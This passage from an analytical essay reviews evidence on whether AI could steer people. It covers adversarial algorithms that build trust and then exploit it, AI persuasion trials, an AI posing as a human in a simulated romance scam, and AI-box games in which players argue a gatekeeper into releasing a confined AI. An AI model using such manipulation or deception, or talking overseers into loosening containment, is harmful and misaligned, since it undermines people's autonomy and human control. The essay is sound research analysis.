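| People | Best fixed schedule in the competition | No | about 65% |
| People | RaCaS | Yes | 69.8% |
| People | Adversary trained on a model of other players | Yes | 70% |
| Model of human players | The same adversary | Yes | 76.4% |
| Model of human players | Adversary trained on Q-learners | Yes | 58.1% |
| Simulated Q-learner | Adversary trained on human data | Yes | 55.2% |

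With feedback, a learned model of the average player and a simple rule of thumb performed almost equally well. The comparison is loose because the two algorithms were never tested in the same experiment. If players varied as much in one study as in the other, the comparison could have missed a true difference of about three points in either direction. Still, it is good evidence that an adaptive manipulator can do without a detailed model if it relies on a sound idea of how people tend to respond. Both algorithms were based on such an idea, one drawn from the records of 484 strangers and the other from watching colleagues.

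The 76.4% gives a rough idea of how much a better model could add. Against the network, the adversary's model of the player was exactly right, yet it scored only about six points higher than it did with people. Some of that gap may also reflect differences between the people who supplied the training data and those who played later. A better adversary might have done more with the same model, so 76.4% isn't an upper limit.

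In a newer study, *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar et al. (2026) put an AI assistant on teams of people. The assistant behaved honestly for the first ten rounds, then tried to damage the team's decisions for the next 15. To do this, it used a model based on cognitive psychology against 12 teams and a model learned from data against 13. With both models, average scores fell below what the researchers expected from the first ten rounds. The learned model did slightly more damage, but with so few teams the difference may not be reliable.

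The table shows a smaller benefit from feedback than the argument for it might suggest. A fixed schedule that ignored everything the player did still moved people about 15 points above an even split. Adaptive algorithms moved them about 20, so three-quarters of the effect needed no feedback. The fixed schedule did well because people respond to rewards in similar ways, and because a wrong guess about one choice affected only that choice. The same errors would do much more damage in a 20-step script that fails at the first unexpected response.

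### The players who barely moved

Individual players differed widely from the averages. Under RaCaS, the standard deviation was about 17 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one player in eight would have chosen the target no more than half the time. Some players chose it almost every time. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues show the player ranked 207th out of 262 as an example of weak bias, and that player kept going back to the other option.

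Under RaCaS, players who resisted by splitting their choices fairly evenly did slightly better, collecting 28 rewards on average, while the rest collected 24.6. The rule left many of the other option's rewards until the end, where players who were still exploring could find them. But the average player had only three or four cents at stake.

A player who tossed a coin before each choice would have been completely immune to the algorithm. The coin would pick the target half the time whatever the algorithm did, and would find half of the 50 rewards on average. RaCaS players earned about the same, since their average was no better than chance. In control theory too, this kind of unpredictability protects people, though few people would want to decide about their savings this way.

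At 70%, these algorithms fall well short of the strong steering claim. A manipulator who needed one particular choice would fail three times in ten, even with players who had no reason to care which option they chose. The algorithms also controlled everything players could learn about the options, and the players didn't know the algorithms were working against them. The retired teacher, by contrast, can look up a fund's record or ask his daughter about it.

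In *Attractor Inversion*, a reanalysis that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues tried to explain what such adversaries change in people. They fitted a very small neural network to players' behaviour and looked for its fixed points. A fixed point is the leaning at which a player would settle if the same event kept happening, such as choosing one option and getting nothing. With an adversary, the fixed point for one kind of unrewarded choice moved from −0.24 to +1.11. If these figures are log odds, as the paper's other units suggest, the player's chance of choosing one of the options rose from 44% to 75%.

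The paper's two published abstracts describe this result differently. In one, adversaries reshape the "entire attractor landscape" of a person's decisions. In the other, George and colleagues report that players' responses to missing rewards shifted in this task, but their responses to rewards did not. The narrower description is more informative. It suggests that steered players had learned to react less to a missing reward, as one would expect if the target repeatedly resumed giving rewards after a short wait. This may be ordinary learning in a rigged environment. A session of 100 choices can't show whether the change would last after the rigging ended.

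George and colleagues also report that a player's fixed point beforehand predicted how far the adversary would move them, with a correlation of −0.60, which would account for about 36% of the variation between players. They class 36% of players as resistant, and these players had started out almost indifferent between the options. If the study measured susceptibility as the change from the starting point, part of the correlation would arise automatically, because people whose first measurement is extreme tend to have a less extreme second one. If the finding holds up, a little knowledge of individuals would help a manipulator mainly by showing whom to approach.

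### Mistakes and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues tried their method on two other tasks. In the first, players saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for one kind, which made up 90% of them, but not for the other. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no feedback from the current player. It had been trained on data from 770 earlier players, who were more likely to press by mistake late in the task. It therefore moved the rare shapes towards the end, but still spread them out, because a cluster would have kept people alert. The 139 new players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

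Without feedback, the adversary had a real but small effect, with players making only about two more errors in 350 trials. George and colleagues found a dramatic change in the fitted model for this task too, where the fixed point for the rare shapes flipped from −2.81 to +1.32. A large shift in a fitted model can therefore accompany a small shift in what people do.

The other task was an investment game, and the adversary again used feedback. In each of ten rounds, the player received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which chose what share to pay back. Its designers trained one version to make as much money as possible. This version repaid generously at first to win the player's trust, and returned up to 75% to encourage players who invested very little early on. It then cut its repayments sharply and paid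 back nothing in the last round. A swindler might similarly let the teacher withdraw a small profit before asking for his savings.

This version earned significantly more from 209 players than a partner that repaid at random. A random partner is easy to beat because it sometimes hands back everything. Dezfouli and colleagues didn't compare this version with a fixed plan, such as repaying half for six rounds and then nothing, so we can't tell how much of the profit came from watching the player. They also didn't test people both with and without feedback in either of the other two tasks. The competition is the better test of what feedback adds.

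The researchers trained a second version to make the two sides' total earnings as equal as possible, a goal many players would presumably have welcomed. Repayments alone couldn't always equalize a round. A player who invests x units keeps 20 − x, while the adversary receives 3x, so if x is less than 5, the player ends the round ahead even if the adversary repays nothing. The adversary therefore had to persuade cautious players to invest more. It repaid them generously in the early rounds, much as the greedy version did, and later adjusted its repayments to how much they invested. When a player invested 10 units, for example, it returned about a third of the 30 it received, leaving each side with about 20. With 155 players, the gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with either the greedy version or the random partner. In the opening rounds, a cautious player would have had little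 evidence to distinguish the fair partner from the greedy one.

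## How far do conversations with AI systems move people?

The algorithms in those laboratory tasks controlled every reward a player could receive, but an AI system in a chat controls only its own words. The person reading them already has opinions and can argue back. Several large trials have measured how much such conversations persuade people, and some have compared AI systems with people who persuade for a living.

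### AI against trained persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The effects below are how much further people moved than a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The researchers instructed the AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information.

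The researchers gave the human persuaders a good chance of winning. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited the best to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy statements that all the persuaders would argue for, had about eight paid hours to research them, and could win up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

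| Persuader | Average shift (percentage points) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 9.7 | 4.2 |

The first four rows compare each group with the AI's average over three experiments, about 12.9 points. The last two rows use the AI's result in the same experiment, about 13.9 points. Compared with that result, the uncoached debaters trailed by 6.0 points.

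No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The debaters spent eight hours training with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any moment in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but they improved by only one point, which could easily be due to chance.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. It attributed most of the variation between studies to the model, the design of the conversation and the subject, though it included few studies. The AI's lead therefore probably depends on using recent models and letting them write at length. It may also be smaller when the human persuader is a friend or speaks face to face.

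Among people who at first opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans. This is a large effect for a 15-minute conversation, but about half of the initial opponents still did not support the statement.

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers raised it by about 7p. AI was about three times as effective, but the difference was only 15p a person. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with AI than with canvassers. Even if those extra donors gave the whole pound, they would account for only 6p of the 15p, so most of the difference came from donors giving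 more. AI can therefore affect what people do with money as well as what they say, at least when the sum is small and many people already like the cause.

### Volume or feedback?

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed in some conversations, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

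In this experiment, AI seems to have beaten expert debaters because it could say more. The constrained AI could still read every reply and adjust to it, and its conversations had as many exchanges as before. If it had been winning because it read people better than the debaters did, it should have kept some of its lead. The experiment therefore gives no sign that AI used feedback better than they did.

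The amount of text the AI produced explains the lead better than it explains the whole effect. The limits cut the AI's output from about 1,900 words per conversation to about 350, but the AI kept around 70% of its effect. The 9.7 points that remained might come from feedback, or from a few good arguments that would have worked just as well in a leaflet.

The limits also cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far the groups moved people, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations between 13 group averages, and the groups also differed in other ways.

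Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. The third would matter most to a manipulator who can't predict people. Suppose each claim independently has a 3% chance of changing someone's mind. Twelve claims would then succeed 31% of the time (1 − 0.97^12), and 37 claims 68% of the time. A persuader who can make every argument doesn't need to predict which one will work, or even notice which one did. This depends on the person being willing to read them all, and participants in these studies were paid for their time.

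Persuading people with facts isn't manipulation if the facts are true. In the earlier British trial, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims. A fact-checking model rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate when GPT-4o was told to rely on information, and 78% otherwise. But the falsehoods may have been a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

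The same trial provides some evidence that choosing each reply carefully helps. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. Choosing replies this way, which is a practical form of local response knowledge, added 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for the more polished commercial ones.

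For the open-source models, using a second model to pick replies also added 1.15 claims per conversation. Elsewhere in the trial, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion, so the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. Most of the gain seems to have come from something other than the number of claims. It may not have come from feedback, however, because the second model could have been picking replies that would have been more persuasive to anyone.

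### Dialogue against a fixed message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the effect of feedback more directly by giving some participants a fixed 200-word persuasive message to read instead of a conversation. GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further in conversation than with its fixed message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further. The fixed messages must therefore have moved people by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as far as the conversations did. In the laboratory task with hidden rewards, a fixed schedule similarly produced about three-quarters of the effect of an adaptive one.

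Argyle and colleagues found hardly any gain from conversation. In two experiments in May 2024, with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on teachers expressing political views in class. Some people read a single message and others had a six-turn conversation, and both formats shifted views by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points, so they would probably have revealed a gain as large as the one in Britain.

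One version of the conversation used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks questions and lets people find their own reasons to change. GPT-4 supplied no arguments and worked only with what each person said. Argyle and colleagues had expected this method to be the most persuasive, but it was often the least persuasive, and on immigration it had no clear effect. In the British trial, instructions based on deep canvassing, which relies on listening and shared experience, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Responding closely to what someone says may do little to persuade them if the persuader has nothing new to tell them.

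The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results on conversation. The British conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while the American treatments took between a few seconds and a few minutes. The models, countries and issues also differed. The most interesting difference is in content. In the American study, Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise each text in one sentence, and found that the core arguments were much the same in messages and conversations. The British conversations had room for many facts that wouldn't fit into 200 words, so conversation may have helped there mainly because it delivered more information. This is a guess, because one-sentence summaries can't show whether the American messages and conversations contained equally many facts.

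To isolate the effect of adaptation, researchers could deliver the same facts with and without it. Suppose Anna discusses immigration with an AI that chooses each fact in response to what she says. Ben, whom psychologists would call a yoked control, then receives the same messages in the same order and at the same pace, whatever he replies. The researchers would first remove references to Anna's remarks so that the messages still made sense. If people in Anna's position changed their views more than people in Ben's, the difference would come from adaptation. A third group could read all the messages at once as an article, which would show whether taking turns itself makes the messages more persuasive, perhaps by holding people's attention.

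The researchers would also have to count people who leave the conversation early, because feedback might help the AI keep people talking. Ben may give up sooner because the AI ignores him. The test would need many participants. If opinions after the conversation have a standard deviation of 20 points among people who started with the same opinion, detecting a 3-point benefit four times in five takes about 700 people per group, and detecting a 1-point benefit takes about 6,400.

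### What is left afterwards

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues surveyed people again a month after they talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 2,782 people rate their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

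This supports the suggestion that influence fades once a manipulator loses contact with a person. To change someone's mind for good, the manipulator would have to contact them repeatedly.

Each attempt to persuade the same person may work less well than the last. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and rewarded them for accuracy. For each question, a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for either the right or the wrong answer, which the researchers assigned at random. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. People chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer humans argued for 59.9% of the time.

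People who took a quiz alone got about 30% of the answers wrong. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time. Claude therefore turned roughly 15 answers in every hundred from right to wrong, and human persuaders turned about eight.

Claude started the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, while the humans' success stayed level. Most of the decline came when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. People's compliance also fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after they had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, with no comparable drop for human persuaders. Liu and colleagues infer that people learned to discount an unreliable adviser. These analyses were exploratory, but a second model, DeepSeek v3, produced a similar pattern.

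The quiz design made the lying unusually easy to discover, because the persuader argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A patient manipulator would give good advice until the one occasion that mattered. Claude's influence did not decline significantly when it argued for correct answers, so the quiz is better evidence that frequent deception becomes less effective over time than that persuasion does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave for future work whether the effects of repeated honest-looking conversations add up, level off or fade.

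### A week of friendly messages

In romance-baiting scams, fraudsters befriend or court people online for weeks or months before steering them into fake investments. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the early stages of such a scam in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted with two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours' training, and the other was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

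The AI got 46% of volunteers to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners. Volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it at least 70% of their messages. One described its company as "almost addictive". The AI made mistakes that might have ended a scripted approach, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice, but volunteers readily accepted its excuses. Some briefly suspected it was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it wasn't.

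The difference in compliance is striking, but with 22 volunteers it amounts to only about six people. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, so part of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. The human partners did the job as part of their normal work at a university and had no particular reason to excel at it. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of experience and are often trafficking victims working under threat.

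The study also removed the target's best defence, which is to end contact. Volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so an awkward remark from the AI was unlikely to end the relationship. Even so, after a week of daily contact, the AI got only 46% of the volunteers to install a free app, although they trusted it more than the human partners. Real scams ask for far more, though they also take longer, and the study didn't measure how many of the 46% would have sent money.

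### From an average to a particular person

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions in their trial would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. If everyone in the second group moved by exactly 26.5 points, someone who started at 30 out of 100 would end just in favour, at 56.5, while someone who started at 10 would still be opposed, at 36.5.

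People move by different amounts, and trials of this kind can't measure how much the AI changed any one person's opinion. Each participant has either the persuasive conversation or the control conversation. Researchers can compare the two groups' averages, but a participant who moved by 30 points after the persuasive conversation might have moved by 10 anyway, just from reading the question a second time.

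In the quiz, some people followed Claude on only one question in ten and others on all ten. With so few questions, chance would produce roughly half of that variance, and the rest reflects real differences in how easily people were moved.

Better models may raise these numbers. Across the models in the earlier British trial, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. On that trend, even a millionfold increase would add less than 10 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so changes in later training can also improve persuasion. A superintelligence might also persuade by methods that no current model uses, and we can't estimate how well those would work from a trend fitted to current models.

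A manipulator could also try again. If every conversation converted 48% of the remaining opponents, three conversations would convert 86% of them (1 − 0.52^3). However, the people left after the first conversation are likely to be harder to persuade than the original group. If 40% of opponents would never change their minds through argument, no number of conversations would convert more than 60%. The trials don't show how large this group is, or whether the retired teacher belongs to it.

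## What do the AI-box games show?

Unlike the people in those trials, the target in an AI-box game has decided in advance to resist persuasion. One person plays an AI confined to a computer, and the target plays a gatekeeper who has the power to release it and knows that the AI player wants this. They exchange typed messages for about two hours, and the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to let the AI out.

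Yudkowsky devised the game in 2002 to answer people who wanted to keep an advanced AI in sealed hardware, with a text channel to its programmers as its only outside contact. He thought a superhuman AI would talk someone into releasing it. They replied that they could always say no, and that they couldn't imagine any words that would change their minds. He offered to play the AI and to pay the gatekeeper $10 if he failed to persuade them to release it.

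### The rules

The first two games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky then wrote fuller rules for later players. The AI player may lie and use any kind of emotional pressure, but can't offer or threaten anything in the real world beyond the agreed stake. The AI player doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released, or by persuading the gatekeeper to accept something that a real AI could use to escape, such as a blueprint for a dangerous machine.

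The gatekeeper must keep talking until the minimum time is up, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. The AI player decides the result of any test in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both must treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree.

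Refusing is easy in one way, because a gatekeeper can lose every argument and still keep the AI in. But the rules also remove the defences that most people would use first. Unlike the retired teacher dealing with the swindler, a gatekeeper can't hang up, sleep on an offer or ring a relative.

### The public record

Yudkowsky won both of the early games. His essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) describes three more, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could get them to release him. He won the first of these and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

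Another forum user, Tuxedage, played as often. His *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013) reports one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, after an earlier loss as the AI. He used stricter rules, under which the gatekeeper had to consider what the AI player wrote and couldn't read other websites during the game. Later in 2013 he lost twice more as the AI and then won once. His record of three wins and three losses therefore seems to include only two wins as the AI.

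Players on both sides have written later accounts. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* and *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* describe losses by the AI player. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) broke with custom by publishing how a gatekeeper came to give in. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), a gatekeeper called datawitch described losing to a housemate called Ra.

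| Date | AI player and opponent | Money at stake | Length | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky, against Nathan Russell | $10 | At least 2 hours | AI |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky, against David McFadzean | $20 | At least 2 hours | AI |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky, third game | Thousands of dollars | Not given | AI |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky, fourth and fifth games | Thousands of dollars | Not given | Gatekeeper, twice |
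| January 2013 | Tuxedage, first game | Not given | Not given | Gatekeeper |
| By September 2013 | Fjoelsvider, against Tuxedage | Not given | Not given | Gatekeeper |
| By September 2013 | Tuxedage, against SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 more on release | Not given | AI |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage, against Alexei | $300 to play, $750 on release | 2.5 hours | Gatekeeper |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage, against an anonymous player | $300 to play, $750 on release | 5 hours | Gatekeeper |
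| By December 2013 | Tuxedage, against an anonymous player | Not given | Not given | AI |
| By 2015 | Game described by pinkgothic | Not given | Not given | AI |
| After 2013 | Author of *I played as AI in AI Box*, against an anonymous player | Not given | 2 hours 20 minutes | Gatekeeper |
| Not given | Author of *Gatekeeper Victory*, against DaemonicSigil | Not given | Not given | Gatekeeper |
| By 2024 | Ra, against datawitch | None | About 4 hours | AI |

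The AI player won seven of these 15 games, a surprisingly high share given that the gatekeeper only has to keep saying no. But this share is a poor estimate of how often AI players win, because many gatekeeper wins may go unreported. Tuxedage wrote that the gatekeeper should win by default and called any exception a "statistical anomaly". Several forum users mention in passing that they once won as gatekeeper, and one of them wondered whether people leave such predictable results unreported. If the AI player won one game in ten, and players wrote up every AI win but only one gatekeeper win in nine, then 100 games would produce about ten reported wins for each side.

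AI players seem to win less often when the gatekeeper has more money at stake. Players reported the stakes for nine of the games. The AI player won all four in which releasing the AI cost the gatekeeper $40 or less, but only one of the five in which it cost hundreds or thousands. If stakes made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. However, unreported gatekeeper wins are probably most common in casual games, which would make the AI players' record at low stakes look better than it was. Also, before his last win, Tuxedage raised his price to $3,000 to play and another $3,000 if the gatekeeper released the AI. If that gatekeeper paid it, AI players won two of six expensive games, and the probability of such a split by chance rises to about 7%.

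### Did the AI players know their opponents?

Tuxedage strongly recommended a script, because he found no time to think during a game. That sounds like open-loop persuasion, but he also believed that no single approach works on everybody and that the AI player has to find out what will move this particular opponent. According to one reader, Tuxedage prepared 40 approaches for SoundLogic and used only eight. Choosing among prepared approaches during play takes much less foresight than predicting a conversation step by step, though it still takes a good sense of what kind of person the opponent is.

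He lacked that sense in his game against Alexei. The two already knew each other, and Tuxedage expected Alexei's personality and strong feelings about AI to make him an easy opponent. He called misreading Alexei his first and greatest mistake, because it led him to rely on methods that turned out to be weak. He lost despite having more experience and preparing harder than in earlier games.

Alexei had also changed the rules so that the gatekeeper decided what was true in the story. He came to believe he would have lost under the original rules. If he was right, the AI player's power to invent evidence may have mattered more than his judgement of Alexei. A real AI could claim to have a cure for cancer, but nobody would have to believe it.

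The anonymous gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage in September had read his earlier accounts and knew that he relied on scripts. The gatekeeper deliberately misled him, and Tuxedage didn't notice until halfway through. In control theory terms, his measurements were wrong, so his corrections were wrong too. Once he noticed, he dropped the methods that weren't working and kept the gatekeeper talking well past the minimum time, but he still lost because his later arguments depended on the effect of the earlier ones.

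The gatekeeper gave the plan more credit in his own account. He said that a prepared move forced him to take the discussion seriously, and that he recognised the move just before it was too late. So both players thought that preparation had brought the AI close to winning. They also agreed that the gatekeeper could defend himself partly because he could predict the AI player.

Ra (who uses the pronoun "it") had the advantage of living with its opponent. datawitch wrote that Ra knew its target well, but that an AI with access to someone's private chats would too. Tuxedage advised gatekeepers never to play against friends, partly because friends can tailor their arguments better. Yudkowsky has said only that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way", which could mean that he studied carefully beforehand, adjusted quickly during the game, or both.

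The players' explanations therefore support the reply from feedback less than one might expect. The players describe adjusting during play, but most put more weight on preparation and on understanding the opponent. None claims to have forecast the conversation. Their accounts suggest that steering someone determined to refuse takes rather more than knowing which way the next small push will move him, but far less than forecasting the whole conversation.

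These explanations may also be wrong. A player who loses can blame a misreading when no approach would have worked, and a gatekeeper who has paid $300 for a game has a reason to find the opponent impressive. Tuxedage raised this second possibility. The players also forecast their own results badly. Tuxedage gave himself a 90% chance against Alexei, before the change of rules, and 85% against the anonymous gatekeeper, and lost both games. Those gatekeepers were closer, giving him 2% and less than 1%, but datawitch had been equally sure of winning against Ra and lost.

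### What the secrecy hides

Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he expected anyone who learned how a gatekeeper had lost to say that it wouldn't have worked on them. Much the same happened when pinkgothic published a method. The highest-rated comment was that a person who was really worried about a dangerous AI would never do what this gatekeeper did. But a reader who can resist one approach may still give in to another that someone chose for him.

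Secrecy still seriously limits what the games can show about prediction, because without transcripts nobody else can check whether a winning AI player followed a plan or reacted to what the gatekeeper revealed. Outsiders also can't tell whether the player manipulated the gatekeeper or gave good reasons. Some readers have suspected that gatekeepers gave in to make people take the danger of AI more seriously. Yudkowsky denies having bribed anyone or broken the spirit of the game, and other forum users read the logs of two of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. That is good evidence that those games were real, but it doesn't show that the gatekeeper would have acted the same way with a real AI.

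One reader of datawitch's account suggested, as a compromise, that a trusted third party read the log and publicly answer a few questions about it. The third party could say, for example, whether the AI player changed course after a particular reply, and whether that player had prepared the argument that worked. The answers would reveal little about either player, and we would learn more about prediction from them than from the whole record so far.

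### Who plays, and for what

The players are an unusual group. Nearly all the accounts come from one forum, whose members tend to take long arguments about AI seriously, and some readers thought this made them easier to persuade than most people. In his early games, Yudkowsky agreed to play only against people who favoured confining AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Tuxedage accepted the highest bidders, who were presumably very curious about the game. Alexei wanted to know how other gatekeepers could have lost. Someone who has paid to find out what being persuaded feels like may listen more openly than a guard whose job is to refuse.

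Gatekeepers also know that nothing terrible will happen if they give in. The gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the third game later wrote that he had intended not to care about the money, because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. Another forum user pointed out that prisoners and guards play something like this game every day, and that the prisoners almost always lose. The user gave no figures, but the comparison is fair because a guard who opens the door may lose his job.

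Playing for money can also make the game less realistic in one way, because it gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even if releasing the AI would be the right decision in the story. A real gatekeeper might have strong reasons both to release the AI and to refuse, for example if it offered a treatment for his sick child. A game played for a lot of money may therefore measure the gatekeeper's obstinacy better than his judgement.

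After datawitch's account appeared, two readers offered to play gatekeeper at odds of ten to one, staking at least $10,000 against $1,000. An AI player who could win more than one game in 11 would profit on average. One reader declined to compete because he expected to lose. The unclaimed bet suggests that few players think they could beat a motivated stranger, but this is weak evidence, since many people who liked the odds would still not risk $1,000 on a single game.

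### Two readings of the same games

On the first reading, any win by the AI player is enough. Yudkowsky's opponents had claimed that they could always refuse, and a single release disproves that. datawitch couldn't imagine losing to someone of roughly equal ability, but then lost. Alexei won, but concluded that failing to think of a persuasive argument is "a terrible method" of estimating one's own chance of being persuaded. The best-supported lesson of the games, which survives most objections to them, is that people who are certain they will refuse are sometimes wrong, even when they know exactly what the other person wants.

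When guarding something dangerous, even a small chance of giving in can be too much. If a gatekeeper who can switch off every other safeguard has a 1% chance of giving in, the whole system is at most 99% safe, and the danger grows if the AI can approach many gatekeepers. One answer is to make an escape attempt less likely, for instance by designing an AI that would not gamble on a 1% chance of success. Another is to require several people to agree before anyone can release the AI, which Yudkowsky listed as a variant that others might test.

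On the second reading, the games show that even the best-known AI player had no general power over people. He lost two of his three high-stakes games and won the other against a gatekeeper who was trying not to care about the money. This is a sound objection to citing the early wins as proof that a clever talker can get anything from anyone, but his record is a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do, because a human was playing its part. As datawitch points out, a real superintelligence would be faster and more knowledgeable, and might talk to its gatekeeper for eight hours every working day.

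The readings are compatible because they concern different claims. The AI player's wins count against the claim that a person can always refuse, and the losses count against the claim that a skilled human can get nearly anyone to give in. Neither comes close to testing the strong steering claim. A test would need an AI player far more capable than any human, and some gatekeepers with a great deal to lose by giving in.

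The wins also seem to have changed what gatekeepers did more than what they believed. On reflection, SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision to release the AI, and compared it to a phase that the game had brought on. The gatekeeper who lost the third of Yudkowsky's games still favours confining AIs where that makes sense. But a real AI would need its persuasion to last only until the gatekeeper opened the box.

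## How do coercive groups change people they cannot predict?

An AI-box gatekeeper has to hold out for only a couple of hours, but some groups keep people for weeks or years and decide whom they talk to, what they read and sometimes when they sleep. Control over a person's company and information, called milieu control, is a third way to steer someone, besides predicting their responses and adjusting to them turn by turn. The group restricts what a person can see, hear and do until most of their possible responses lead to the same result.

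A group could change someone it cannot predict by preventing him from leaving. Suppose a man under pressure has a 1% chance each day of giving in and a 5% chance of walking out for good. His chance of ever giving in is one in six. If the group locks the door and nothing else changes, he will eventually give in, after 100 days on average, and his chance of lasting a year is under 3%. The group has learned nothing about him and still can't tell which day he will give in. But the calculation assumes that everyone's daily chance of giving in is always above zero.

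### A doctor in a Shanghai cell

In 1954 and 1955, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people in Hong Kong who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme of confession and re-education. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) describes one of them under the name Dr Charles Vincent. Vincent was a Frenchman who had practised medicine in China for twenty years. The authorities arrested him in Shanghai and put him in a bare 8-by-12-foot cell with eight Chinese prisoners, who were further along in their own reform and could earn credit towards release by reforming him. They and the judge told him to confess his crimes but didn't say what they were.

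Vincent first said he was innocent, and the judge had him handcuffed and chained. He then invented an American spy ring, but couldn't keep the details consistent, and the judge rejected the story. On the third night he began to report every conversation with friends he could remember from his twenty years in China, and his captors pressed him for more. They kept him awake for eight days and nights. After about two months, he was describing ordinary remarks as espionage, such as his comment to an American journalist that he had seen the Communist army's horse-drawn artillery. The officials then removed his chains and let him sleep. Three times he objected to something in his confession, and each time they put the chains back on for two or three days.

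Vincent's captors could do all this without forecasting what he would say. They had to recognise an unsatisfactory answer and know that almost anyone who is in pain and hasn't slept wants relief. They had also closed off the alternatives, chaining him for denials and interrogating him again for careless lies. Later, in group study sessions lasting ten to sixteen hours a day, a week of silence counted as resistance, and if he voiced a doubt, his cellmates argued with him until he dropped it.

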